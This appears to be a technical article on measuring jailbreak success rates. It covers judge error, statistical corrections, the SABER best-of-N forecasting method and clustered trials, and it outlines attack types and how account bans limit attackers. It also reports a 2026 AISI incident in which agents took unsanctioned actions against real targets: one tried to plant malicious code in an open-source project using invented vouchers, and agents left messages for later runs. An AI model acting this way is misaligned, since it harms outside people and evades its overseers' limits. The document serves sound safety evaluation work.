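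Even if the developer's fix cut the true rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, the measured rate would fall only from 1.09% to 1.01%.

Published judges are often less accurate than the one in this example. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets. The best was JADES, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each. Its false-positive rates on the two datasets were 5.8% and 3.9%. On the second, where 73 of 330 responses were harmful, the paper's figures imply that 87% of the responses JADES flagged were harmful. If only 0.1% of responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, that share would be about 2%. The false-positive rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because this dataset leaves out explicit refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge.

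Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a judge handles rare events. A judge from the JailbreakBench project agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the second dataset, but only 64.7% of the outputs it flagged were actually harmful. A judge that called every response harmless would have been 78% accurate on that dataset, and would be 99.9% accurate if only 0.1% of responses were harmful.

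Some judges instead err mainly by missing harmful outputs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested one dedicated classifier and three general models on 596 human-labeled outputs. The classifier found 97.4% of the harmful outputs, and 83.5% of the outputs it flagged were harmful, so it would report about 17% more successes than the human labelers. Of the outputs the general models flagged, 81% to 94% were harmful, but these models found only 6% to 65% of all the harmful outputs, so the least sensitive one would make a dangerous model look nearly safe.

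### False positives under repeated sampling

Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B without an attack, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one response per request, the success rate had been zero with all three judges. The ASR@100 was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the model judge. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

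Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge's errors are independent, they build up over repeated responses just as the successes of the hypothetical model B did. For a model that never produces a harmful output and a judge with a false-positive rate f, the chance of at least one false success in k responses to a goal is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With a false-positive rate of f = 1%, a harmless model would appear jailbroken on 63% of goals after 100 responses each, and on 98% after the 392 that Huang and colleagues drew. With a rate of 5%, which is low for keyword matching, it would appear jailbroken on more than 99% of goals within 100 responses. We can therefore learn almost nothing about Llama 2 from the 100% in this experiment.

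The worst case is when the judge's errors are independent across responses. If a tester draws 100 responses per goal and keeps the best (k = 100), holding false successes below 5% of goals then requires a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one harmless output in 2,000. If the judge instead always misreads the responses to the same 1% of goals and never errs on the others, the false success rate stays at 1% however many responses the tester draws. Real judges fall between these cases, so an error rate measured on single responses can't be applied to a best-of-k result. Testers have to validate the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best response.

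The model judge's 50% could also be an artifact, since a false-positive rate of only 0.7% could produce it. The best evidence that it isn't is a manual review of the responses, which found a success rate of about 42% and had high agreement with the model judge on the cases it had counted. Nguyen and colleagues call this review informal because it relied on one author's subjective judgment. It still suggests that Llama 2 sometimes answers requests that it nearly always refuses.

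*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) points out that false positives unfairly favor attacks that make many attempts. It recommends accounting for the judge's false-positive rate when testing whether such an attack is significantly better than another, and checking the first attack's apparent successes by hand.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If the two error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

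estimated true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. In the example above, the correction gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is the correct rate.

In practice, testers have to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have labeled. Suppose they label 1,000 harmless outputs and find that the judge flagged 10. The estimated FPR is 1%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.5% to 1.8%. With those limits, the corrected true rate ranges from 0.6% down to −0.8%. The true rate of 0.1% raises the measured rate by only 0.09 points, while the real FPR could be almost half a point below the estimate or 0.8 points above it. Testers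 therefore can't distinguish this model from one that never fails, and truncating the negative values to zero would only hide this uncertainty. Even if they knew everything else exactly, they would need nearly 50,000 labeled harmless outputs to tell a true rate of 0.1% from zero.

The correction works much better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. On 164 labeled pairs, the judge correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get a confidence interval, the study resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for both error rates and reapplying the correction. The interval therefore includes uncertainty about the judge as well as differences between papers. But with three errors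 in 94, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 1% to 9%, so a calibration set of this size would be too small to correct the rate of a one-in-1,000 event.

### How a judge can create a false ranking

When testers use the same judge for two models, its errors cancel out only if it has the same error rates on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures fit a judge with a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on one model, and 90% and 30% on the other. For rare events, a much smaller difference in error rates can distort the comparison. If both models have a true rate of 0.1% but the judge's FPR is 1% on one and 2% on the other, the second model's measured rate will be about twice the first's.

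Such differences arise because models write differently. Chouldechova and her co-authors cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. Beyer and colleagues had two common judges score 5.27 million outputs from 25 models under ten attacks. The gap between the two judges' success rates varied by model, up to 24 points, and by attack, up to 25 points. They had no human labels for these outputs, so they couldn't tell which judge was more accurate.

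Beyer and colleagues also found a published comparison where human labels changed the conclusion. In 2024, Guan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. With an automated judge, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against o1 and 21% against Claude, figures that Beyer and colleagues read off a chart. If the two models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance about four times in 1,000. With human labels, the rates were 8% and 10%, and a gap the size of this smaller one would arise by chance 38% of the time. Most of the apparent difference came from the judge, which overestimated Claude's rate by 11 points and o1's by less than 5. o1 may still be safer, since 313 prompts are too few to rule out a modest difference, and Guan and colleagues had larger internal tests to support their broader conclusions.

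The Rogan–Gladen correction can make a false ranking worse if testers measure the judge's error rates once and use them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two models answering biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, which excluded the correct ranking.

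The cause is the denominator, TPR − FPR, called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator, including the error from using the wrong model's calibration. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends that testers report J for each model and the difference between models, with confidence intervals for both, and weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models.

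### Reviewing flagged outputs and newer corrections

For a rare behavior, people can read every output that the judge flags. In the example with 100,000 outputs, that means reading 1,089 outputs instead of collecting nearly 50,000 calibration labels. The reviewers would confirm 90 and discard 999, and the measured rate would fall from 1.1% to 0.09%, just below the true 0.1%. The reviewers must be accurate, though. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless outputs they read, they will add about ten false successes to the 90 real ones.

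Reviewing only the flagged outputs leaves out the harmful ones the judge missed. In the example, the judge missed ten, but a judge that finds only 6% of harmful outputs would miss 94 out of 100. Testers can also label a random sample of the outputs the judge passed to check for this. The audit quickly exposes a judge that misses many common failures, but it is weak when failures are rare. Here the ten missed outputs are spread among nearly 99,000, so a sample of 1,000 will contain none of them about 90% of the time. Even if testers find none, up to about 0.4% of the passed outputs could plausibly be harmful. The review then gives a fairly firm lower figure of 0.09% for the overall harmful rate, and the audit gives an upper figure of roughly 0.5%.

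Newer statistical methods combine a small set of human labels with a large set of judge verdicts. One of them, PPI++, starts from the rate in the human-labeled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = human-labeled rate + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the labeled sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the method falls back on the human labels instead of magnifying the judge's errors. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate calibration for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its 95% interval still excluded the true value.

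PPI++ helps little with rare jailbreaks. In the 0.1% example, the best λ is only about 0.08 because so few of the judge's flags are real. The estimate is hardly better than the rate in the human-labeled sample, and a random sample of 1,000 outputs would contain one harmful output on average. The efficient influence function estimator performs about the same as PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts when samples are large. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a maximum-likelihood estimate that places limits on the judge's error rates. For a one-in-1,000 event, such limits would help only if the testers knew the false-positive rate to within less than a tenth of a percentage point.

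## Predicting success at 1,000 attempts from 100

Measuring ASR@1,000 directly on 159 goals takes 159,000 attempts, each with a verdict from a judge. Making 100 attempts per goal and calculating the rest of the curve would take a tenth as many. The one-attempt rate isn't enough for this calculation, as the hypothetical models A and B showed, because the curve also depends on how the chances of success are spread across goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER, which estimates this spread from a small test and uses it to extend the curve.

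John Hughes and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that −log(ASR@k) fell roughly as a power law, a × k^(−b), for most of the models they attacked. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues later set out to explain this result in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks −log(ASR@k) by the same factor. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR, the share of goals that the attacker has not yet achieved.

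### A distribution of difficulty

SABER assumes that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, θ. This chance covers everything that varies between attempts, namely the attacker's prompt, the model's response and the judge's verdict. Given θ, the attempts are independent. Across goals, θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

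θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

The mean is α/(α + β). A small α puts many goals' success rates close to zero, and a small β puts many close to one.

Testers never observe θ. They observe that goal i had kᵢ successes in n attempts. Averaging over all the values that θ might have gives the probability of each count, known as the beta-binomial distribution. SABER chooses the α and β that make the counts for all K goals most probable, by maximizing

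ℓ(α, β) = Σ log B(kᵢ + α, n − kᵢ + β) − K log B(α, β)

where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. A simpler method would calculate kᵢ/n for each goal and fit a curve to those fractions, but that treats 0 successes in 100 as proof that θ is zero. The likelihood allows for the possibility that the goal was hard and the attacker unlucky.

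To get from α and β to a forecast, consider the failures again. N attempts at one goal all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaged over the Beta distribution, this becomes

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N, the second ratio is close to N^(−α), which gives the scaling law

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The share of goals not yet achieved therefore falls as a power law with exponent α. Feng and colleagues mostly use an "anchored" version of the law, which replaces the constant in front with the rate that the testers measured at n attempts:

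ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The anchored version needs only α from the fit. It also starts from a measured point, which reduces the error somewhat if the true distribution isn't quite a Beta.

Feng and colleagues use a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution in their simulations. Its mean is 0.4/4.4, so 9.1% of attempts succeed on average. The table compares this distribution with a case in which every goal has the same 9.1% chance.

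| Attempts per goal | Goals follow Beta(0.4, 4) | Every goal at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.99% |

A tester who has measured 74% success at 100 attempts and estimated α as 0.4 can calculate the success rate at 1,000 attempts by hand. The attacker has not achieved 26% of the goals after 100 attempts. Multiplying 26% by (100/1,000)^0.4, which is about 0.40, leaves roughly 10% unachieved after 1,000 attempts, so the predicted success rate is about 90%. Achieving 95% of the goals would take about 6,600 attempts per goal.

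### Why hard goals slow the curve

The attacker succeeds on the easy goals first, so the remaining goals are harder on average, even though no individual goal gets harder during the test. With a Beta distribution, after n failed attempts on a goal, the next attempt has an average chance of success of α/(α + β + n). For Beta(0.4, 4), that chance is 9.1% at the start, 2.8% after ten failures, 0.4% after 100 and 0.04% after 1,000.

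This also explains how the average over goals can follow a power law even though, for any single goal, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential pattern goal by goal in Hughes and colleagues' data on 159 harmful requests, where the average followed a power law for most models. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of success probabilities near zero behaves like θ^(b−1). A Beta distribution has that shape with b = α. Meta's Llama 3 8B, the one exception in the data, fits this explanation. Attackers achieved every goal against it within the allowed attempts, so no group of very hard goals slowed the curve, and the success rate rose faster than a power law predicts.

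Because the exponent depends on the hardest goals and the one-attempt rate mostly on the easier ones, the ranking of two attacks can reverse as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues observed this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. An attack in which a trained model wrote text to add to the request had a higher ASR@1 than one that randomly changed the request's spelling and capitalization. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 attempts they had achieved 93% of goals, compared with 75% for the added text.

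The fitted distributions explain the reversal. The trained attack's was Beta(0.16, 0.44), with a mean of 27%, and the random changes' was Beta(0.37, 2.14), with a mean of 15%. But the first distribution piles up at both ends. It puts about 26% of goals below a chance of one in 1,000 per attempt, compared with about 11% for the random changes. The trained attack works very well on some goals and hardly at all on others, so more attempts help it less. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α means risk grows quickly with more attempts. Their own formula implies the opposite.)

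### How accurate the forecasts were

To test SABER, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with two judges, for a total of 12 combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and calculated the actual ASR@1,000 from the results. They then forecast ASR@1,000 using only 100 attempts per request, drawn at random from the 10,000, and repeated this five times.

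They compared SABER with a baseline that treats each goal's observed success rate as its true rate, θ, and calculates the chance of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − θ)^N. The table shows five of the 12 combinations. One judge was a classifier trained for HarmBench, the benchmark that supplied the requests, and the other was GPT-4.1-mini following written instructions.

| Attack | Target | Judge | Actual ASR@1,000 | SABER | Baseline |
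|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained additions | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random changes | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random changes | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Random changes | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |
| Model rewriting | Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

The paper gives SABER's mean absolute error as 1.66 percentage points in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction, and the baseline's as 12.04 in both. The 12 errors in the full results table average 1.66 for SABER and 12.04 for the baseline, so 1.66 is correct. A later passage gives 1.8 and 9.4 for what appears to be the same setting, without explaining the difference. SABER is much more accurate than the baseline by any of these figures.

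The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assigns zero chance to any goal with no success in the first 100 attempts. Its forecast for 1,000 attempts can therefore never exceed the ASR the tester has already measured. If a goal has a 0.3% chance of success per attempt, all of the first 100 attempts will fail 74% of the time, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once 95% of the time. The baseline predicts no success at 1,000 attempts for about three-quarters of such goals.

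SABER's own errors mostly go in the same direction. Its forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, a tendency Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Underestimating ASR is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Errors in percentage points also look small when the ASR is near 100%. In the last row of the table, SABER was off by only 2.3 points, but it predicted that 3.6% of goals would resist 1,000 attempts when only 1.3% did. A developer relying on that forecast would expect nearly three times as many goals to remain safe as actually did.

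Feng and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval for the anchored forecast by inserting the upper and lower limits for α into the formula. This interval leaves out the uncertainty in ASR@n. If the 159 goals are a random sample from a larger population, a measured ASR@100 of 74% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, which adds nearly three points either way to the forecast for 1,000 attempts in the Beta(0.4, 4) example.

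Testers can reduce the uncertainty by choosing how to divide their attempts among goals. In Feng and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues fitted a beta-binomial model to the same kind of problem a few months before SABER, in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). They recommend an uneven split, in which the next attempt always goes to the goal with the fewest successes so far. Easy goals need less testing because a goal with a 25% chance of success per attempt is practically as certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts as one with a 75% chance.

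Kazdan and colleagues also explain why testers shouldn't draw a straight line through the first 100 points on a logarithmic plot. The points all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The curve may also have a different slope later on. On their data, straight lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

### Where the assumptions fail

The Beta distribution is convenient, but there is no strong reason to expect success rates across goals to follow it. In Feng and colleagues' tests of fit, nine of the 12 combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. A bad fit doesn't reliably indicate a bad forecast, since the marginal combination had the largest forecast error, 6 points, but the two that failed had errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points.

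Biroli (2026) tested the assumption over a longer range in *Escaping Alignment*. He attacked two small Qwen models with 400 harmful requests, fitted several curves to the first 100 attempts, and compared their predictions with results up to 10,000 attempts. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off, whereas SABER predicts that it settles at α. The Beta model's estimate of the share of goals not yet achieved was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 for one Qwen model and almost 2 for the other. Biroli's own model, in which the logarithms of the goals' success probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 1.2.

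If the exponent rises, a forecast that holds it fixed will predict too few successes, which may be why most of SABER's errors were underestimates. On one of the two models, though, the Beta forecast was as accurate as Biroli's up to about 300 attempts, so his results are stronger evidence against Beta forecasts for 10,000 attempts than for 1,000. Biroli also compared his own forecasting method with a rival on data he collected, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison on large commercial models.

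The size of the test set can also change the shape of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) derives a power law for one regime and much faster exponential growth in success for another. Biroli saw a similar switch in his data but attributes it to the limited number of goals. After enough attempts, only the hardest goal in the set still matters, and a single goal always follows an exponential curve. When he repeated the calculation with random subsets of the 400 requests, the switch came later in larger subsets, as his explanation predicts. If the curve speeds up near the end, the cause may therefore be one or two unusual goals.

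Some goals may be impossible for a given attack. A Beta distribution has no goals with a probability of exactly zero, so SABER's forecast always approaches 100% in the end. Feng and colleagues describe a variant for cases where a share π of goals can never succeed, perhaps because a filter blocks every request on the topic:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α))

If 10% of goals are impossible and the rest follow Beta(0.4, 4), the ASR is 66% at 100 attempts and 80% at 1,000, and it can never pass 90%. The share of impossible goals, π, is hard to estimate because 100 failures are not enough to distinguish a zero chance of success from a chance of one in 10,000. The two would give very different forecasts for a million attempts. Under Biroli's stricter judging rules, up to 43 of 400 requests never succeeded. He treats them as too hard for the test to measure, without assuming that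 they are impossible.

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when an attacker repeatedly runs the same automated attack. The assumption excludes attackers who learn from each refusal, as Kazdan and colleagues state for their version of the model. Someone who adapts well will achieve more goals than a forecast from random resampling predicts, so the forecast isn't an upper limit on what a skilled person can do. Someone who keeps sending slight variations of a bad idea may achieve fewer goals than predicted.

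SABER's forecast for 1,000 attempts assumes that the provider never intervenes, but a real service may block an account long before then. Suppose a provider blocks each account after 20 attempts. With Beta(0.4, 4), an attacker who uses one account per goal will achieve about 52% of goals, and needs 50 accounts per goal to reach the 89% that SABER forecasts. If the attacker has to divide one account's 20 attempts among several goals, the rate is lower. ASR@1,000 is most relevant to attackers who can open many accounts, or who run an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody can ban them.

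Judge error is harder to deal with, because SABER forecasts the judge's verdicts rather than actual harm. For the random changes against Llama 3.1 8B, the actual ASR@1,000 was 98% with the HarmBench classifier as judge and 88% with GPT-4.1-mini. That gap is larger than any of SABER's 12 forecast errors. False positives also build up over repeated attempts, as in any best-of-k rate, and SABER extrapolates them to 1,000 attempts along with the real successes.

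A forecast can match later test results closely even when most of the "successes" in both are the judge's errors, as Biroli's experiment shows. His main judge flagged 4.4% of one model's responses, but people who checked a sample without knowing the judge's verdicts found only 14% of the flagged responses harmful. The HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3% of the same responses, and 79% of those were harmful. His forecasting model predicted the curve well with either judge.

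### When every attempt must succeed

SABER counts a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender*, by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of the chipmaker Qualcomm, proposes the opposite rule, which counts a goal only if all k attempts succeed. If p is a goal's chance per attempt, the two rules give

at least one success: E[1 − (1 − p)^k]

every attempt succeeds: E[p^k]

where E is the average over goals. The rules agree at k = 1 and then move in opposite directions. With Beta(0.4, 4) and ten attempts, the attacker achieves 41% of goals under the first rule and 0.02% under the second. Hard goals determine how the first rate behaves at large k, and goals on which the attack almost never fails determine the second.

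A developer can use the first rule to judge whether a persistent attacker who can recognize a good answer will eventually get one. The second shows how many jailbreaks work dependably, which matters to someone who wants to pass a prompt on to others, or to a developer who needs failures that reproduce on demand to check a repair. The second rule is a poor measure of safety against persistent attackers, because a prompt that works half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding ten times in a row, but a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

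In tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one, including a drop from 96% to 80% for one attack. They conclude that published success rates are inflated, but k in their experiment counts repeated verdicts by the judge, not repeated attempts by the attacker. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it gave the same verdict every time. The experiment measures how inconsistent the judge is and provides little evidence about how dependable the attacks are.

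The drop also doesn't show that a single verdict is biased upward. A judge whose verdicts vary can miss a harmful response as well as flag a harmless one. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row corrects only the false flags and makes misses much more common. If a judge flags a truly harmful response 90% of the time, it will flag that response ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

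## Nineteen actions in 122 test runs: trials that are not independent

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks, and had given them access to the open internet. Some of the agents had targeted real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

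Dividing 19 by 122 gives an average of 0.16 actions per run, not a 16% chance that a run goes wrong. The 19 actions took place in only 10 runs, so 8.2% of runs had at least one. If the actions had been scattered independently across the runs, about 18 runs would have had at least one.

The average also hides large differences between the seven models in the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an action | Share of runs | Actions |
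|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The 8.2% figure depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all seven models had received the same number of runs and behaved as they did here, the overall share would have been 3.4%.

With 10 runs in 122, the 95% Wilson interval goes from 4.5% to 14.4%. For Mythos 5 alone, it goes from 11% to 35%. Both intervals assume that the runs were independent, but AISI's account contradicts this. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram covering 34.5 hours of one run, in which the agent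 took several connected actions and left a fake message for the next agent. If only three of the nine Mythos 5 agents would have acted without help from earlier ones, the rate for an isolated run would be 7%, not 21%.

AISI writes that the 19 cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. Each of the nine Mythos 5 runs had at least one action, so no single run can account for more than nine of the 19, and that line of activity probably spanned several runs.

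Runs can also share a cause without any contact between them. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI doubts that this fully explains the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but nobody told agents in any of the runs what they could do with their internet access.

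Nobody has published a measure of how strongly the 122 runs depended on one another. If they carried only as much information as 30 independent runs, the interval around 8.2% would widen to about 2.6% to 23%. That interval would still apply only to repeats of the same evaluation, which used two simulated networks. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other contexts.

### Where dependence comes from

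Repeated samples of one prompt are the simplest kind of cluster, since they share everything except the random draws. Variants of one template share almost as much. A tester who inserts 50 topics into each of 20 templates has 1,000 different prompts, but if the model has learned to recognize a template, all 50 of its variants may fail.

A model reads its earlier replies in a conversation before writing the next one, and it may be more likely to comply with a request if it complied with the previous one. The nearly five attacks per conversation in Conley and Chang's multi-turn test are therefore not independent trials. Attempts by the same tester are also related, because people reuse approaches that worked. In the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, the 464 participants averaged almost 600 attempts each.

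Stopping after a success creates a different problem, because the number of trials then depends on their outcomes. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of success, and a tester works on each goal until the first success, then estimates that goal's rate as one divided by the number of attempts. Averaged over many goals, these estimates come to 4.7%. A success on the third attempt enters the average as 33%, and long runs of failures can't offset it because no goal's rate can fall below zero. In this example, the tester can remove the bias by dividing all the successes by all the attempts. When goals differ in difficulty, though, that figure gives the hard ones extra weight because they take more attempts.

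This partly applies to AISI's count too. An agent's unsanctioned action triggered the alert, and within an hour AISI staff had stopped all related evaluations and ended every run. The number of runs and the length of the last ones therefore depended partly on what the agents did.

### What 5,000 trials are worth

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the trials in a cluster are. It is the correlation between two trials from the same cluster, and it equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. If prompts are the clusters and the prompts' elicitation probabilities p average μ, then

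ρ = Var(p) / [μ(1 − μ)]

ρ is 1 for the hypothetical model A, whose prompts each either always or never succeed. It is 0 for model B, whose prompts all have the same 1% chance of succeeding, and 0.09 for model C, in which one prompt in 10 succeeds 10% of the time and the rest never succeed.

To see what this does to an average, take m trials from one cluster, each with variance v. If they were independent, the variance of their total would be mv. Correlated trials add a covariance of ρv for every ordered pair, and there are m(m − 1) such pairs. The variance of the total is then

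mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger clustering makes the variance. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would provide the same information.

Sampling 100 randomly chosen prompts 50 times each gives 5,000 trials. If ρ = 0.185, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.185, or about 10, so these trials estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 500 independent trials would. This value of ρ is the correlation under the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution that Feng and colleagues used in their simulations, since ρ = 1/(α + β + 1) for a Beta distribution.

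| Samples per prompt | Total trials | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 375 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10 | 497 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 93 | 536 |

Adding more samples per prompt can't raise the effective sample size above the number of prompts divided by ρ, which here is 100/0.185, or about 540. Going from 5,000 trials to 50,000 on the same 100 prompts adds the equivalent of about 40 independent trials. A tester who treats the 5,000 trials as independent gets an interval of 8.3% to 9.9% around the average success rate of 9.1%, but the trials are equivalent to about 500 independent ones, which give an interval of 6.9% to 11.9%. Spreading the same 5,000 trials over 1,000 prompts, with five samples each, would raise the effective sample size to almost 2,900.

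Clustering can matter even when ρ is small, because the design effect also grows with the size of the clusters. In the contest with 464 participants, a correlation of 0.01 between one person's attempts would give a design effect of nearly 7, so the 272,000 attempts would carry about as much information as 40,000 independent ones. That number would be lower if a few people made most of the attempts.

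All this applies when the prompts represent a wider population, in which case the 5,000 trials give as precise an estimate as 500 independent ones. If the tester only wants the average over these 100 prompts, differences between prompts add no uncertainty, and the same trials give as precise an estimate as about 6,100 independent trials on prompts drawn at random from the list. The figure is higher than 5,000 because every prompt gets exactly 50 tries, so chance doesn't affect how often each prompt is tried.

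### Intervals that allow for clusters

Cluster-robust standard errors are the most common correction. The ordinary formula squares each trial's deviation from the overall rate and then adds up the squares. The cluster-robust formula adds up the deviations within each cluster first and squares the totals:

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ over clusters (Σ over trials in the cluster (y − p̂))²]

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose one prompt succeeds in all 50 samples when the overall rate is 9%. Each trial deviates by 0.91. The ordinary formula counts 50 × 0.91², or about 41, for this prompt, while the cluster-robust formula counts (50 × 0.91)², or about 2,070. If successes and failures within a prompt balance out around the overall rate, the prompt adds almost nothing.

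Evan Miller of Anthropic introduced many AI evaluators to this correction in a 2024 paper, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He found that clustered standard errors on popular benchmarks could be more than three times as large as the ordinary ones, which means a design effect above nine.

The cluster bootstrap gets a similar result by simulation. The analyst draws whole clusters at random with replacement, keeps all the trials in each, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recalculated rates. Drawing individual trials instead would ignore the clustering and again make the interval too narrow.

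Multilevel models describe the sources of variation explicitly. A simple one for tests with several prompts in each of several scenarios is

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + u + v

where a is the overall level, u is a prompt's departure from it, and v is a scenario's. The analyst assumes that the departures follow a bell curve and estimates how wide each curve is. The beta-binomial model behind SABER is a multilevel model with a single level of clusters. Multilevel models can separate variation between prompts from variation between scenarios, and they shrink the estimates for clusters with little data toward the average. In exchange, the analyst has to make assumptions about the shape of the curves that a small test can't check.

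All three methods do poorly with few clusters. Cluster-robust errors tend to be too small, and analysts partly compensate by using a multiplier larger than the usual 1.96, about 2.4 for seven clusters and 12.7 for two. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 30 to 50 clusters. Bowyer and colleagues, whose simulations also covered clustered questions, found that the standard intervals were unreliable in small evaluations and recommended a Bayesian multilevel model. NIST's 2026 report also uses multilevel models to estimate performance beyond a fixed set of questions, and AISI has published a framework for such models, HiBayES. With very few clusters, though, a Bayesian interval depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions about how much clusters differ.

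The AISI incident has too few clusters for these methods to work well. If an analyst bootstraps the seven models as clusters, about 9% of random draws of seven will include neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol, and each of those draws will have a rate of zero. The interval would therefore start at 0%, even though the behavior occurred. If the two simulated networks are the clusters instead, only three combinations can be drawn.

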